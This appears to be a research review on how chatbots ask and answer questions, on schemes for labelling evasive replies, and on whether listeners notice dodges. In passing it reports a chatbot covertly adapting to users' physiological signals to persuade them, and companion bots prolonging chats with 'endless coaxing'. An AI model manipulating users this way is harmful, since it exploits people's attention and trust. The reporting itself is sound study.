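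The measure also counts rhetorical questions and misses invitations to reply that have no question mark. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot arguing against the use of AI in writing asked a participant whether this would not gradually weaken writers, which was an argument phrased as a question. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of small talk, a robot ended a reply by telling the user to "feel free to ask" if they had more questions. That line has no question mark, but it invites the user to speak next, much as a question would. The researchers called such lines dead ends because they give the user nothing particular to respond to.

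### How often newer chatbots ask

The first widely used assistants based on large language models asked users few questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the assistants did. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, users made only 1.7 times as many.

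Part of that gap comes from the definition. Shaikh and colleagues counted "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, and a user who wants a job done will naturally say such things more often than the assistant doing it. The datasets also involved different tasks. Still, the people who played assistants also had jobs to do for their users, and they asked far more than the language models did. The language models tended to supply extra material instead, which can mean guessing what the user will want next rather than asking. In 45% of their turns they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

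Even when giving emotional support, where one might expect more questions, older models asked them less often than people did. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compared 322 support conversations involving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 50 between people. The models relied heavily on advice and information, and were about twice as likely as human supporters to repeat the same kind of move from one turn to the next.

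Some recent chatbots ask a question in almost every reply. *Sensed but Not Told* tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people in Mandarin and, in one condition, adapted to their physiological signals without telling them. The study used the same measure as See and colleagues, the share of replies with a question mark, which averaged 91.9% in the ordinary condition and 67.9% when the bot was adapting. The adapting bot's conversations were slightly shorter, by 0.77 turns on average, and participants rated it as more persuasive. It is unknown whether asking fewer questions helped to persuade them, because the adaptation could have changed other things about the replies.

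These figures show that a modern chatbot can ask questions at almost any rate, depending on its training, instructions and task. They don't show a simple trend from few questions to many, because the early logs come from general assistants, while the bots with high rates had to interview or persuade people, which gave them a reason to ask.

### How users take routine questions

Users give mixed answers when researchers ask them directly. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared three styles of chatbot for health coaching. 67.7% of users ranked a "facilitative" coach first. A directive coach came second, and an "interrogative" one, built around asking questions, came last. One participant complained that open-ended questions followed by a suggestion made the conversation feel "one sided". Experience with chatbots also seemed to matter. Of the users with moderate or extensive experience, 29.2%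 liked the directive coach best, but none of the less experienced users did, so a single question rate is unlikely to suit both groups.

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant said that follow-up questions "helped pull out some important information". Another found them repetitive and felt that some had already been answered. The second complaint is serious because asking for information the user has already given suggests that the chatbot missed it.

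Asking several questions at once creates another problem, because the user has to decide which one to answer. *More than Chit-Chat* describes a small-talk robot that responded to a user who was learning the piano by asking why they had started, whether a particular moment had inspired them, what challenges they had met and what they liked to play. Any one of these would have been a good follow-up, but the researchers classed the whole reply as unfocused.

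The timing of questions also matters. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, reported that their companions ended every turn with a follow-up question, a pattern the paper calls "endless coaxing". One man told his companion he felt down, talked about it, and then said he felt better. The conversation could have stopped there, but the companion asked him to describe the better feeling too and offered him options to choose from. Each question showed an interest in him, so counting follow-up questions would make the exchange look like a success.

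General assistants have become known for ending replies with an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" Unlike the questions in the PersonaChat experiment, these are requests for permission to do more work and show no curiosity about the user, so the finding that people enjoyed frequent questions does little to support them. An offer can save effort when it suggests something the user would have wanted but not thought of. It becomes formulaic when it follows every reply, whether or not there is anything useful left to do.

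Complaints about chatbots' questions are easy to find, but they come from people annoyed enough to write them down, so they can't show how common the annoyance is. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer admits that nobody can be rude to a machine, but says that not answering such a question feels like leaving somebody "on read". Evidently, a person can feel pulled to answer a question even when they know that no one is waiting.

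Others object for practical reasons. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question*, a user wanted to feed ChatGPT's output straight into another program, but the closing offer got in the way. The user wrote that GPT-4o would drop the offer on request, but GPT-5 ignored the instruction.

ChatGPT has a setting for showing follow-up suggestions, but turning it off made no difference for the TechRadar writer, who eventually found another way. It didn't work for users in the forum thread *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions* either, and one called the switch a placebo. The setting may control suggestions displayed by the app without affecting what the model writes. If so, the label is misleading, since a user who wants fewer questions is likely to try it.

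*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Programmers used GitHub's Copilot assistant to check whether medical-records software met privacy requirements. They were more satisfied when the assistant took the initiative more often, and less satisfied when its replies were long. However, taking the initiative includes more than asking questions. The result is also fragile, because the analysis started with 21 possible predictors and only 32 conversations, and one conversation supplied 12 of the 36 turns in which the assistant took the initiative.

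The same study gives a reason not to choose a question rate by satisfaction alone. The assistant's success at the task did not predict how satisfied the programmers were. They mostly agreed with its assessments, even though these matched experts' assessments poorly. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an assistant for the qualities that pleased these users, because doing so would make it more convincing when wrong without making it more accurate.

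### What developers have done about it

OpenAI has briefly acknowledged the problem of closing lines. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 improved the tone of its follow-ups and reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes give no rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. Both phrases can also introduce statements, so a program that counts question marks might not detect any improvement.

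Earlier notes suggest that the company has been pushing its models in more than one direction. In April 2025 it made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It withdrew the latest GPT-4o update four days later because the model had become too agreeable, so the withdrawal isn't evidence about the model's questions. On 3 March 2026, less than two weeks before the change to teasers, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and less of the overly declarative phrasing that can interrupt a conversation. The notes don't connect the two updates, but a model that learns to avoid abrupt endings might plausibly pick up the habit of ending each reply with a teaser.

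Outside the companies, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots avoid "engagement hooks", which include any tactic that prolongs a conversation beyond what the user asked for. This rule doesn't depend on frequency, so an offer to convert the rest of a recipe could be acceptable when an equally frequent teaser about a secret ingredient would not be.

The team tested 26 models against nine such rules, using opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations and another language model as the judge. The best model, Grok 4.7, broke a rule in 13.8% of the checks. That figure also covers flattery, claims to human experience and other faults, so it doesn't measure how often Grok asks needless questions. The main test also looked at only one reply per conversation, where a closing offer may seem helpful. Users object to getting one every time, and a judge can detect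 that repetition only by reading several replies in a row.

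## The ways a question can go unanswered

People can respond to a question in many ways without answering it. Researchers have classified these responses in most detail for political interviews, where journalists ask pointed questions and politicians often have reasons not to answer. Much of the classification also applies to ordinary conversations, but it has gaps that matter when the speaker is a chatbot.

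### Why people avoid answering

In the 1980s the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues proposed that people equivocate because of their situation, not because they are dishonest by nature. In their theory, people do this when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them but they still have to reply. If a friend asks what you think of a haircut that you find awful, the truth would hurt and praise would be a lie, so you say, "It's so different!" A politician whose party is split over a new tax is in a similar position, since either "yes" or "no" will anger half the party.

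If the theory is right, politicians should answer less often than people with less to lose. Peter Bull, a psychologist who studies political interviews, compared five studies and found that politicians gave clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, while other interviewees replied clearly to 70–89% (reported in *I Never Said That*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024). The 76% that Stivers found in everyday conversation falls within the range for non-politicians, although she counted answers differently. The gap fits Bavelas's theory, but politicians also get interview training, and these counts can't separate the two explanations.

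Bull and a colleague, Will Strawson, also listed twelve ways of not replying, including ignoring the question, attacking it, making a political point, claiming to have answered already, and taking a question literally when it was not meant that way. Bull had split these into dozens of finer types. That much detail helps an analyst studying one interview closely. But most of the types are rare, so a program would have few examples to learn from, and people without special training would struggle to tell them apart.

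### Nine labels in three groups

Thomas and colleagues therefore reduced the list to nine labels in three groups. A clear reply can mean only one thing. An ambivalent reply looks like a valid answer but can be interpreted in more than one way. In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly withholds the information. The team used the examples in the table, some of which are shortened here, to train its annotators.

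| Group | Label | What the speaker does | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | "You have your own views, don't you?" | "I do." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it | "Are you going to watch television?" | "What else is there to do?" |
| Ambivalent | General | Is less specific than the question requires | "What's your favourite film?" | Three titles |
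| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only one part of the information | "Did you enjoy the film?" | "The directing was great." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the topic but makes a different point | "Did you eat the last piece of pie?" | Praise for the recipe |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Do you like my new dress?" | "We are late." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Acknowledges the question but refuses to answer | "Wouldn't you regard that as a defeat?" | "I am not going to prophesy." |
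| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says that they don't know | "On what date did the government order the refit?" | "I do not know that date." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Was it your decision to release the fund?" | "You mean the public fund?" |

"Ambivalent" replies include both implicit answers and dodges. An implicit reply answers the question, but the listener has to make a small inference to get the information. For example, when Jim asked whether Roy had seen Dennis Rodman, he got the reply "He sold his place". A speaker who dodges gives no information. We therefore can't use the share of ambivalent replies to work out how many questions went unanswered.

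Some boundaries are also debatable. A person who names three favourite films may not have a single favourite, in which case the reply is as specific as it can honestly be.

### Why the questions have to be split first

Thomas and colleagues used 287 interviews with US presidents from 2006 to 2023. Journalists often ask several questions in one turn, so the team had ChatGPT split each turn into single questions and pair each one with the relevant part of the reply. Three annotators read the original exchange next to the split version. They flagged questions the journalist had not asked, added any ChatGPT had missed, and gave each pair one of the nine labels.

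To choose a label, the annotator has to work out what information the question requests and in what form, and then decide whether the reply supplies it. The label determines the group.

The concert example from the start of this reference shows why splitting matters. An annotator who treated the user's message as one question would label the half answer, about the band and the hot hall, as partial. A reply of only "I'd go again" would get the same label, so nobody could tell from the label which question was still open. Splitting the message into its separate questions gives the following labels for the five replies.

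| Reply | "How was the concert?" | "Would you go again?" |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer: "Loud and a bit too long, but yes, I'd go again." | Explicit | Explicit |
| Half an answer: "The band was good, though the hall was far too hot." | Explicit, or perhaps partial | Dodging, or perhaps implicit |
| Change of subject: "I've been looking for a new bike all week." | Dodging | Dodging |
| Open refusal: "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry." | Declining | Declining |
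| Question back: "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" | Clarification | Clarification |

The half answer is difficult to classify even after splitting. The band and the hall are only parts of a concert, just as the directing is only part of a film, but "How was it?" is so open that most people would accept the reply. The reply doesn't mention going again, which suggests dodging, but an annotator who takes the heat as a reason to stay away could call it an implicit "no". The question back doesn't fit clarification exactly either, because the partner is asking about the user's plans and not about what the question meant, but clarification is still the closest of the nine.

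Before this scheme, researchers often used a category called "intermediate reply", which included answers to only part of a question. Thomas and colleagues dropped it because many replies to multi-part questions would have fallen into it. Instead, they used ChatGPT to split those questions into single ones, so their scheme depends on accurate splitting. About 91% of ChatGPT's single questions were accurate, but 7% did not appear in the original interview, and annotators had to add another 1% that it had missed.

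To check that the annotators were still reading the original text, the team secretly added 31 splits written to suggest a wrong label. No annotator chose the suggested label more than 8% of the time.

Presidents gave clear replies more often to single questions than to multi-part ones. Thomas and colleagues suggest that politicians use long answers to multi-part questions to conceal what they have left out. This is plausible, but someone who hears three questions in a row may also just forget one. The research participants who answered only the first of an interviewing bot's bundled questions probably weren't hiding anything.

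### How often the annotators agreed

The finished dataset has 3,445 pairs of questions and replies. About 31% of the replies are clear, 59% are ambivalent and 10% are clear non-replies. If implicit replies count as answers, the presidents answered about 45% of the questions, so any claim about how often politicians evade questions depends heavily on how one treats implicit replies.

All three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs so the team could measure agreement. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64 for the three groups and 0.48 for the nine labels. Given how common each label was, this means two annotators chose the same group roughly 80% of the time and the same label a little under 60% of the time.

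The annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97), but they found it harder to separate clear replies from ambivalent ones (0.65). Among the individual labels, explicit and general replies were particularly hard to tell apart (0.58), because an annotator has to decide how much detail the question called for, and reasonable people will differ on that. An expert settled the cases in which all three annotators disagreed, but those replies remained ambiguous.

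### Romanian presidents

Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) have since applied the same labels outside English. Their dataset, *PolERo*, contains 3,574 pairs from official transcripts of five Romanian presidents between 2001 and 2026. They knew of no similar resource in a language other than English, although Ziembicki, Zwierzchowska and colleagues (2026) had published *POLAR*, a collection of questions and responses from Polish political radio, a few months earlier.

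One Romanian example shows how hard it can be to identify deflection. A journalist asks whether forests are a matter of national security. The president replies that they are a matter of "national spirit" and says he is confident things will improve. The reply is labelled deflection because he stays on the subject of forests but says nothing about security. But he could also mean "No, it's a matter of spirit", which would make the reply implicit. Deflection had the lowest agreement of any label in the Romanian data, with a kappa of 0.36.

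Overall agreement was higher than in English, at 0.84 for the groups and 0.68 for the labels. About 55% of the replies were clear, compared with 31% in English. This difference does not show that Romanian presidents are more forthcoming, because Ștefan and Nisioi discarded 2,053 entries that contained more than one question. They did not trust a language model to split them. If multi-part questions draw fewer clear replies, as they did in English, discarding them raises the share of clear replies. It also makes the annotators' task easier.

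Comparisons within the Romanian data avoid this problem. Explicit answers were less common in press conferences and formal declarations than in the collection as a whole, which also includes interviews. One explanation, based on Bavelas's theory, is that a careless answer may have worse consequences on a formal occasion. But the topics and the journalists also differ between settings, so formality may not be the cause.

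General, partial and deflecting replies tended to be much longer than direct ones. A developer who takes long chatbot replies as a sign of thoroughness may therefore be rewarding replies that don't answer the question directly.

### How well programs assign the labels

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams build programs for the same language task. One of the 2026 tasks used the English presidential interviews, with 237 new pairs for the final test. Teams could assign the three groups, the nine labels, or both. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results.

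The scores use a measure called macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of a program's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of the replies with that label that the program found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect program would score 1.

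| | Three groups | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the leaderboard | 41 | 33 |
| Best score | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Second-best score | 0.85 | 0.61 |

A team called TeleAI came first in both. The median score on nine labels was about 0.52, even though a program got credit for matching any one of the three annotators.

It is somewhat unclear how far the teams improved on the organisers' own program. The overview initially gave that program's score as 0.68 on both versions of the task, so TeleAI had only equalled it on the nine labels. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026) report in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* that the organisers later revised the scores to 0.82 for the three groups and 0.57 for the nine labels. On the revised figures, TeleAI was clearly ahead on both, but only six teams beat the organisers' program on the three groups.

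#### Solving the harder problem first

TeleAI's program did best on the three groups. It chose one of the nine labels for each reply and then looked up that label's group. To choose the label, a language model first sorted each reply into declining, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification, or "other". If it was not confident that a reply belonged to one of the three types of non-reply, it classified the reply again using all nine labels, with instructions about which ones were likely to be confused. It then divided the "other" replies among the remaining six labels.

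Starting with nine labels may help because it makes the program identify what a reply is missing before judging how clear the reply is. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) found that describing the finer labels in GPT-5's instructions raised its score on practice data from 0.64 to 0.72, even when they asked it for only the three groups.

Ștefan and Nisioi found that the approach did not help four smaller models. These models labelled most replies "explicit" or "general", so looking up the group for each label classed too many replies as clear.

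#### The labels that programs confuse

Tran Tan and Dinh Thien break down their results by label. Their best program used Grok-4-Fast, a language model that reasons before it answers, and they tested it on 308 pairs. The table compares its results with how common each label is in the 2024 dataset.

| Label | Share of the dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 31% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
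| Dodging | 20% | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Implicit | 14% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| General | 11% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Deflection | 11% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Declining | 4% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Claims ignorance | 3% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Clarification | 3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 2% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The program found every request for clarification, though these are rare, but missed four out of five dodges, the second most common label. Rarity therefore does not explain the pattern. People who decline to answer or admit ignorance tend to use recognisable phrases, such as "I don't know". Nothing in the wording marks a dodge, so a program has to compare the reply with the question and establish that they are unconnected.

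Language models seem to link replies to questions too easily. When the program missed a dodge, it most often called the reply implicit (26% of the time), general (22%) or a deflection (20%), which all imply some link to the question. It also labelled 42% of implicit replies as explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that it counted replies as direct answers because they stayed on topic, and that step-by-step reasoning can extract a specific meaning from vague political language. People who presume that a reply is relevant can make the same mistake.

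Missing background knowledge can cause the opposite error. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a journalist who asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and hears, "I think Bernanke is doing a great job." This looks like a dodge unless the reader knows that Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve. In their 2024 tests, models did better on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned no people by name, and the smaller models improved the most.

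Confusing a dodge with a deflection doesn't lower a program's score on the three groups, because both labels count as ambivalent. This is a large part of why scores are higher for the groups than for the individual labels. Most of the remaining errors confuse clear replies with ambivalent ones, a distinction the human annotators also disagreed about. Turk and colleagues found this in both systems they analysed, and *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the same problem.

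The best score of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that a program can detect ignored questions, because the ambivalent group contains both replies that answer by hinting and replies that don't answer at all. A program could put every reply in the right group and still fail to distinguish "What else is there to do?" from "We are late."

The rankings also need caution, because differences of a few hundredths between teams mean little. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien calculated a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.57 for their best program on nine labels. Rare labels make the scores especially unstable. If a test contains only four requests for clarification and an otherwise perfect program misses one, its F1 for that label drops to 0.86 and its macro-F1 falls by 0.016, which is close to the 0.02 gap between second and third place on nine labels.

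On the Romanian data, a specially trained model with fewer than 500 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) matched GPT-5.4 on the three groups. Large language models still did better on the nine labels, where the best score was 0.68.

Using a trained program on new material is riskier. Ștefan and Nisioi trained a program only on Romanian and tested it on English, where it labelled 54% of the ambivalent replies as clear. Most replies in its training data were clear, which biased it toward that label. A program trained on presidents' answers could misjudge everyday chats in a similar way.

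### Deferred answers and unresolved questions

Each of the nine labels describes a single reply, but what a speaker says later can change whether the question got an answer. In an example from the annotators' training material, the speaker who did not know the date of the refit went on to say, "I will find out and let the House know." The label is "claims ignorance", a clear non-reply, even though the speaker has promised an answer.

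A speaker defers an answer by putting it off until a later turn. If the answer never comes and nobody gives a reason, the question remains unresolved. The table shows four ways the concert chat could continue.

| First reply | Label | What happens next | The question at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" | Clarification | The user says yes, and the partner describes the concert and recommends going | Answered late |
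| "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" | Clarification | The user says yes, and the partner starts talking about bikes | Unresolved |
| "I've been looking for a new bike all week." | Dodging | Two turns later, the partner says the concert was great and they'd go again | Answered late |
| "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry." | Declining | The conversation moves on | Closed without an answer |

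The labels don't correspond one-to-one with outcomes. Counting clear non-replies would make the refusal look like a failure, although it settled the matter at once and may have been the right thing to say. Counting dodges would include the late answer about the concert but miss the request for clarification that never led to an answer.

To judge a whole chat, a rater needs to keep a list of the questions asked. A question comes off the list when somebody answers it, gives a reason for not answering, or withdraws it with something like "never mind". Any question still on the list at the end is unresolved. If somebody only promises to find out, the question should stay on the list, because "I don't know yet" explains a delay but not why an answer never came.

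Even this method needs judgment about endings. If a user asks a question and closes the window before the chatbot can reply, the question is unresolved but the chatbot has done nothing wrong. A question may also seem unresolved through no fault of the chatbot when a researcher has only the first part of a long conversation.

### Evasion without a motive

Questions in political interviews also go unanswered for different reasons than questions in chats. A politician may lose votes by answering, but a chatbot has no votes to lose. If it answers only one of two questions in a message, it may have overlooked or misread the other. It probably comes closest to a politician's dilemma when its training pushes it both to be helpful and to avoid a certain subject, so that either a full answer or a flat refusal would go against something it has learned.

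The labels can still be useful because Thomas and colleagues classified what a reply does rather than what the speaker intends. In 2021, Elisa Ferracane and colleagues had instead asked people to judge whether politicians' answers were honest or deceptive, a question that makes little sense for a chatbot that has lost track of a message. But labels such as "dodging" and "claims ignorance" still suggest a motive, and a plainer one like "ignores the question" would suit chatbots better.

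Intentions matter more to the person who receives a reply than to someone labelling it. *Why say it that way?* (2019) distinguishes evasions that speakers hope will go unnoticed from blatant ones, and explains most of the blatant ones as politeness. Someone who asks, "Do you like my new dress?" and hears "We are late" may well understand that their partner means no and is trying to be kind. The reply is labelled dodging whether or not the partner meant this. A chatbot that makes an equally irrelevant remark may just have missed the question, and a user who takes the remark as a tactful "no" would then be mistaken.

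## When listeners notice that a question was not answered

A missing answer can lower perceived coherence only if the rater notices that something is wrong. Suppose raters who notice the gap take one point off on a 1-to-5 scale and the others take off nothing. If 40% notice, the average rating falls by 0.4. If nobody notices, the rating doesn't change, even though the user still doesn't have the information.

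### Answering a different question

The main experiments on this concern a familiar trick of politicians, answering a question similar to the one they were asked. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) played people recordings of a mock political debate. They kept one speaker's answer, about the cost of health care, the same and changed only the question before it. Some people heard a question about health care and others heard one about America's drug problem. Afterwards, everyone had to pick the question's topic from four options: education, health care, drugs and the War on Terror.

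In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online. 85% of those who heard the health-care question recalled it correctly, but only 45% of those who heard the drugs question did. Another 40% of the drugs group thought the question had been about health care, mistaking the topic of the answer for the topic of the question.

When a separate group read the answer on its own, 94% matched it to health care. But its wording may have made the dodge harder to notice. The speaker begins by saying he is glad to have been asked, then talks about the cost of "care" and doesn't say "health care" until about two-thirds of the way through. A listener with the drugs question in mind could take all this as background to an answer.

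Rogers and Norton also varied what people listened for. They asked some to think about whether they liked the speakers and others to check whether the speakers answered the questions, and gave the rest no goal. The table shows how many people recalled the question in this study and in the three that followed.

| Study | Condition | Recalled the health-care question | Recalled the drugs question |
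|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No particular goal | 88% | 39% |
| 1 | Social goal (do I like the speakers?) | 78% | 25% |
| 1 | Detection goal (do they answer?) | About 89%, worked out from the totals | 69% |
| 2 | Audio only | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | Video, fluent answer | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | Video, question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | Video, question on screen | 95% | 88% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The detection goal clearly helped. Rogers and Norton also believe that people pursue a social goal by default, which leaves them little attention for whether an answer is relevant. They base this on the lack of a significant difference between the "no goal" and "social goal" groups. But only about 50 people in each group heard the dodge, too few to rule out that the 14-point gap between the groups was real.

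How often people miss a dodge is also uncertain. Study 3 reused the clips from Study 1, but 67% of its participants recalled the drugs question, compared with 39% of the "no goal" group in Study 1. All four studies relied on the same health-care answer, so they are convincing evidence that this dodge can work but don't establish how often dodges work in general.

### What a dodge costs the speaker

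In Study 2, 243 people listened to the debate in a laboratory. A third group heard a question about the War on Terror, followed by the usual answer about health care. This dodge was much easier to spot, and 70% of the group recalled the question. Before the memory test, everyone rated how trustworthy, likeable, honest and capable the speaker was, on scales from 1 to 6. His average rating was 3.46 when he answered the question asked, 3.28 after the drugs question and 2.75 after the War on Terror question. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but the third is clearly lower.

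People who recalled the War on Terror question rated the speaker much lower than those who didn't (correlation of −0.49). This fits the idea that dodging a question hurts a speaker when people notice it, although people who already disliked him may have been listening more critically.

The result for the drugs question is harder to explain. More than half of the people who heard it could recall it, yet those who recalled it rated the speaker about as highly as those who had forgotten it. They may have remembered the question without comparing it with the answer. Or they may have noticed the mismatch and not minded, since drug treatment is related to the cost of health care. Recalling a question therefore doesn't show that a listener noticed the dodge or objected to it.

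Study 3 compared dodging a question with answering it badly. Rogers and Norton added a version in which the speaker answered the health-care question in the same words but with pauses and frequent "um"s and "uh"s. The 275 viewers rated this version 2.78 on average, below both the fluent answer to the same question (3.31) and the fluent dodge of the drugs question (3.24). They recalled the question just as well when he stumbled, so they hadn't lost track of the conversation.

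A low rating therefore doesn't prove that anyone noticed an evasion. The same may be true of typed chats. See and colleagues' more responsive chatbot received a slightly lower listening score, perhaps because its replies made less sense.

### Keeping the question in view

In Study 4, some of the 288 viewers could read the question on the screen while the speaker answered. This raised recall of the drugs question from 39% to 88%. Rogers and Norton conclude that television networks could expose more dodges by displaying questions during debates. They add that a vague caption such as "the economy" might help the dodger, because many different answers would seem to fit it.

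But a question that stays on the screen is easier to remember whether or not viewers compare it with the answer. Recall also rose, from 85% to 95%, when the speaker did not dodge the question. The study reports no ratings of the speaker, so we don't know whether viewers who could see the question thought less of him for dodging it.

In The Jury Expert, Rogers and Norton similarly proposed writing a key question on a board in the courtroom while a witness answers. Katherine James, one of the trial consultants who replied, thought jurors would need less help. In her experience, they expect a direct answer from a witness and are quick to object to the polished openings they tolerate from politicians. If she is right, whether listeners notice an unanswered question also depends on what they expect of the speaker, which none of the four studies varied.

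### What this suggests for text chat

The four studies suggest that three things affect whether listeners notice an unanswered question: how close the reply is to the question's topic, what the listener is trying to do, and whether the listener remembers the question. All the participants were watching or listening to other people talk, so applying the results to someone typing to a chatbot is an extrapolation.

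Users should notice evasions more easily in a chat, because they remember the question they wrote and can usually still see it. A very long reply weakens this advantage by pushing the question off the screen.

Users are probably less likely to notice that a chatbot has missed their question when its reply is on a similar topic. If a user asks about going to a concert again, a reply about bikes is an obvious mismatch. A fluent reply about the band and the hot hall that doesn't mention going again is closer to the health-care answer. Language models are good at staying on topic, so many of their missed answers are likely to be of this second kind.

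Whether a user notices that a question was not answered depends on why they are having the conversation. Someone who needs to know when a train leaves will notice that the time is missing as soon as they try to plan the journey. Someone chatting for company is more like the viewers who were deciding whether they liked the speaker, and may not check whether the question was answered.

An experiment with typed chats suggests that people can miss an unanswered question even when the text is on the screen. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) asked pairs of students to chat for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times in each chat, the software secretly connected them for 30 seconds to members of another pair who were discussing a different cartoon. A student could ask about one set of celebrities and get a reply about another, in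 the same colour and under the same label, "Partner". When the researchers described a mix-up like this to 20 students and professors, all of them expected people to notice it.

At the end, participants could win $3 by correctly saying whether they had received messages meant for someone else. Across two versions of the task, only 21 of the 34 people who had received such messages said so, leaving out six who gave contradictory answers. This probably overstates detection, because 6 of the 20 people in ordinary chats also thought their messages had been mixed up. If 30% of people would suspect a mix-up anyway, only about 45% really detected one.

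Four judges who knew what to look for sorted transcripts into mixed-up and ordinary chats and misclassified only 5 of the 40 mixed-up ones, so the transcripts did contain evidence of the mix-up. This fits the effect of the detection goal in the debate study. It also means a rater checking a transcript for unanswered questions may find many that the user never noticed.

The samples were small, and switching partners disrupts a chat in more ways than leaving one question unanswered. Still, if people can miss that their partner in a written chat has changed, they can presumably also miss that a question was only partly answered.

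### Later studies of evasive speakers

No other team appears to have repeated the debate experiments with the same recordings, but later studies have tested similar ideas. In *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, Barcellos (2025) studied how investors judge managers who take questions about their company's financial results. Investors tended not to notice when a manager answered a different question, and they were unsure how to interpret plain non-answers. When Barcellos prompted them to be suspicious, meaning to withhold judgment and consider other explanations, they became better at recognising both. Suspicion made them more discerning and not just more negative, since they did not mark down managers who had answered properly.

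Investors seem to react when company managers don't answer questions. *Let me get back to you* (Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking, 2022) found that earnings calls with more non-answers had lower share returns and higher expected volatility. But managers have more reason to avoid questions when the news is bad, so the bad news itself may explain part of the reaction.

Clementson (2018), in *Effects of Dodging Questions*, found that dodging a question harmed the speaker, whereas Rogers and Norton had found no harm. He showed people videos of an actor playing a politician in a news interview. According to Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, viewers trusted the politician less if he dodged one question, whether he changed the subject or just said "no comment". About 200 students and about 200 older Americans both reacted this way. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that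 this politician strayed further from the question than the speaker in Rogers and Norton's debate did.

Strong Republicans were less likely than other viewers to notice the refusal, while supporters of either party were better than unaligned viewers at noticing the change of subject. Clementson's analysis suggests that noticing a dodge reduces trust in the speaker, and that trusting a speaker makes people less likely to notice a dodge.

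People can also perceive an evasion that didn't happen. In US presidential debates, many accusations of dodging came when candidates were trying to answer questions about divisive issues such as gun control, according to Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*. In one experiment in *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, 259 voters reacted to a politician in much the same way whether or not he refuted a false accusation of evasion, except for those who found his manner either very deceptive or not deceptive at all.

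Other people's opinions can also affect how listeners judge an answer. *How web comments affect perceptions of political interviews and journalistic control* reports that comments blaming either the politician or the journalist changed how evasive the politician seemed. Similarly, a chat could seem less coherent to a user who has just read complaints that the chatbot never answers questions.

#### Replying with another question

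An evasion can also succeed when the listener notices it but interprets it charitably. *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), by Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer, reports eight experiments on people who answer a question with a question. In the main task, as described by HKUST (2022), the university where Bitterly worked, participants had to sell a painting and could charge more if the buyer already owned another piece from the same collection. When participants asked about this, the buyer followed a script.

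| Buyer's reply | What happened |
|---|---|
| Honest answer | Sellers liked and trusted the buyer but charged more |
| Open refusal | The buyer paid less, but sellers liked and trusted them less |
| Lie that the seller later discovered | The buyer paid even less than by deflecting, but lost much more trust |
| "How much do you want for this piece?" | The buyer paid less than an honest one, and sellers liked and trusted them more than one who refused |

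Sellers seem to have taken the question as a sign that the buyer wanted information, not as an attempt to hide information. In an earlier poster, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017) point out that the buyer ignores the expectation that questions get answers, but relies on the seller feeling bound by it.

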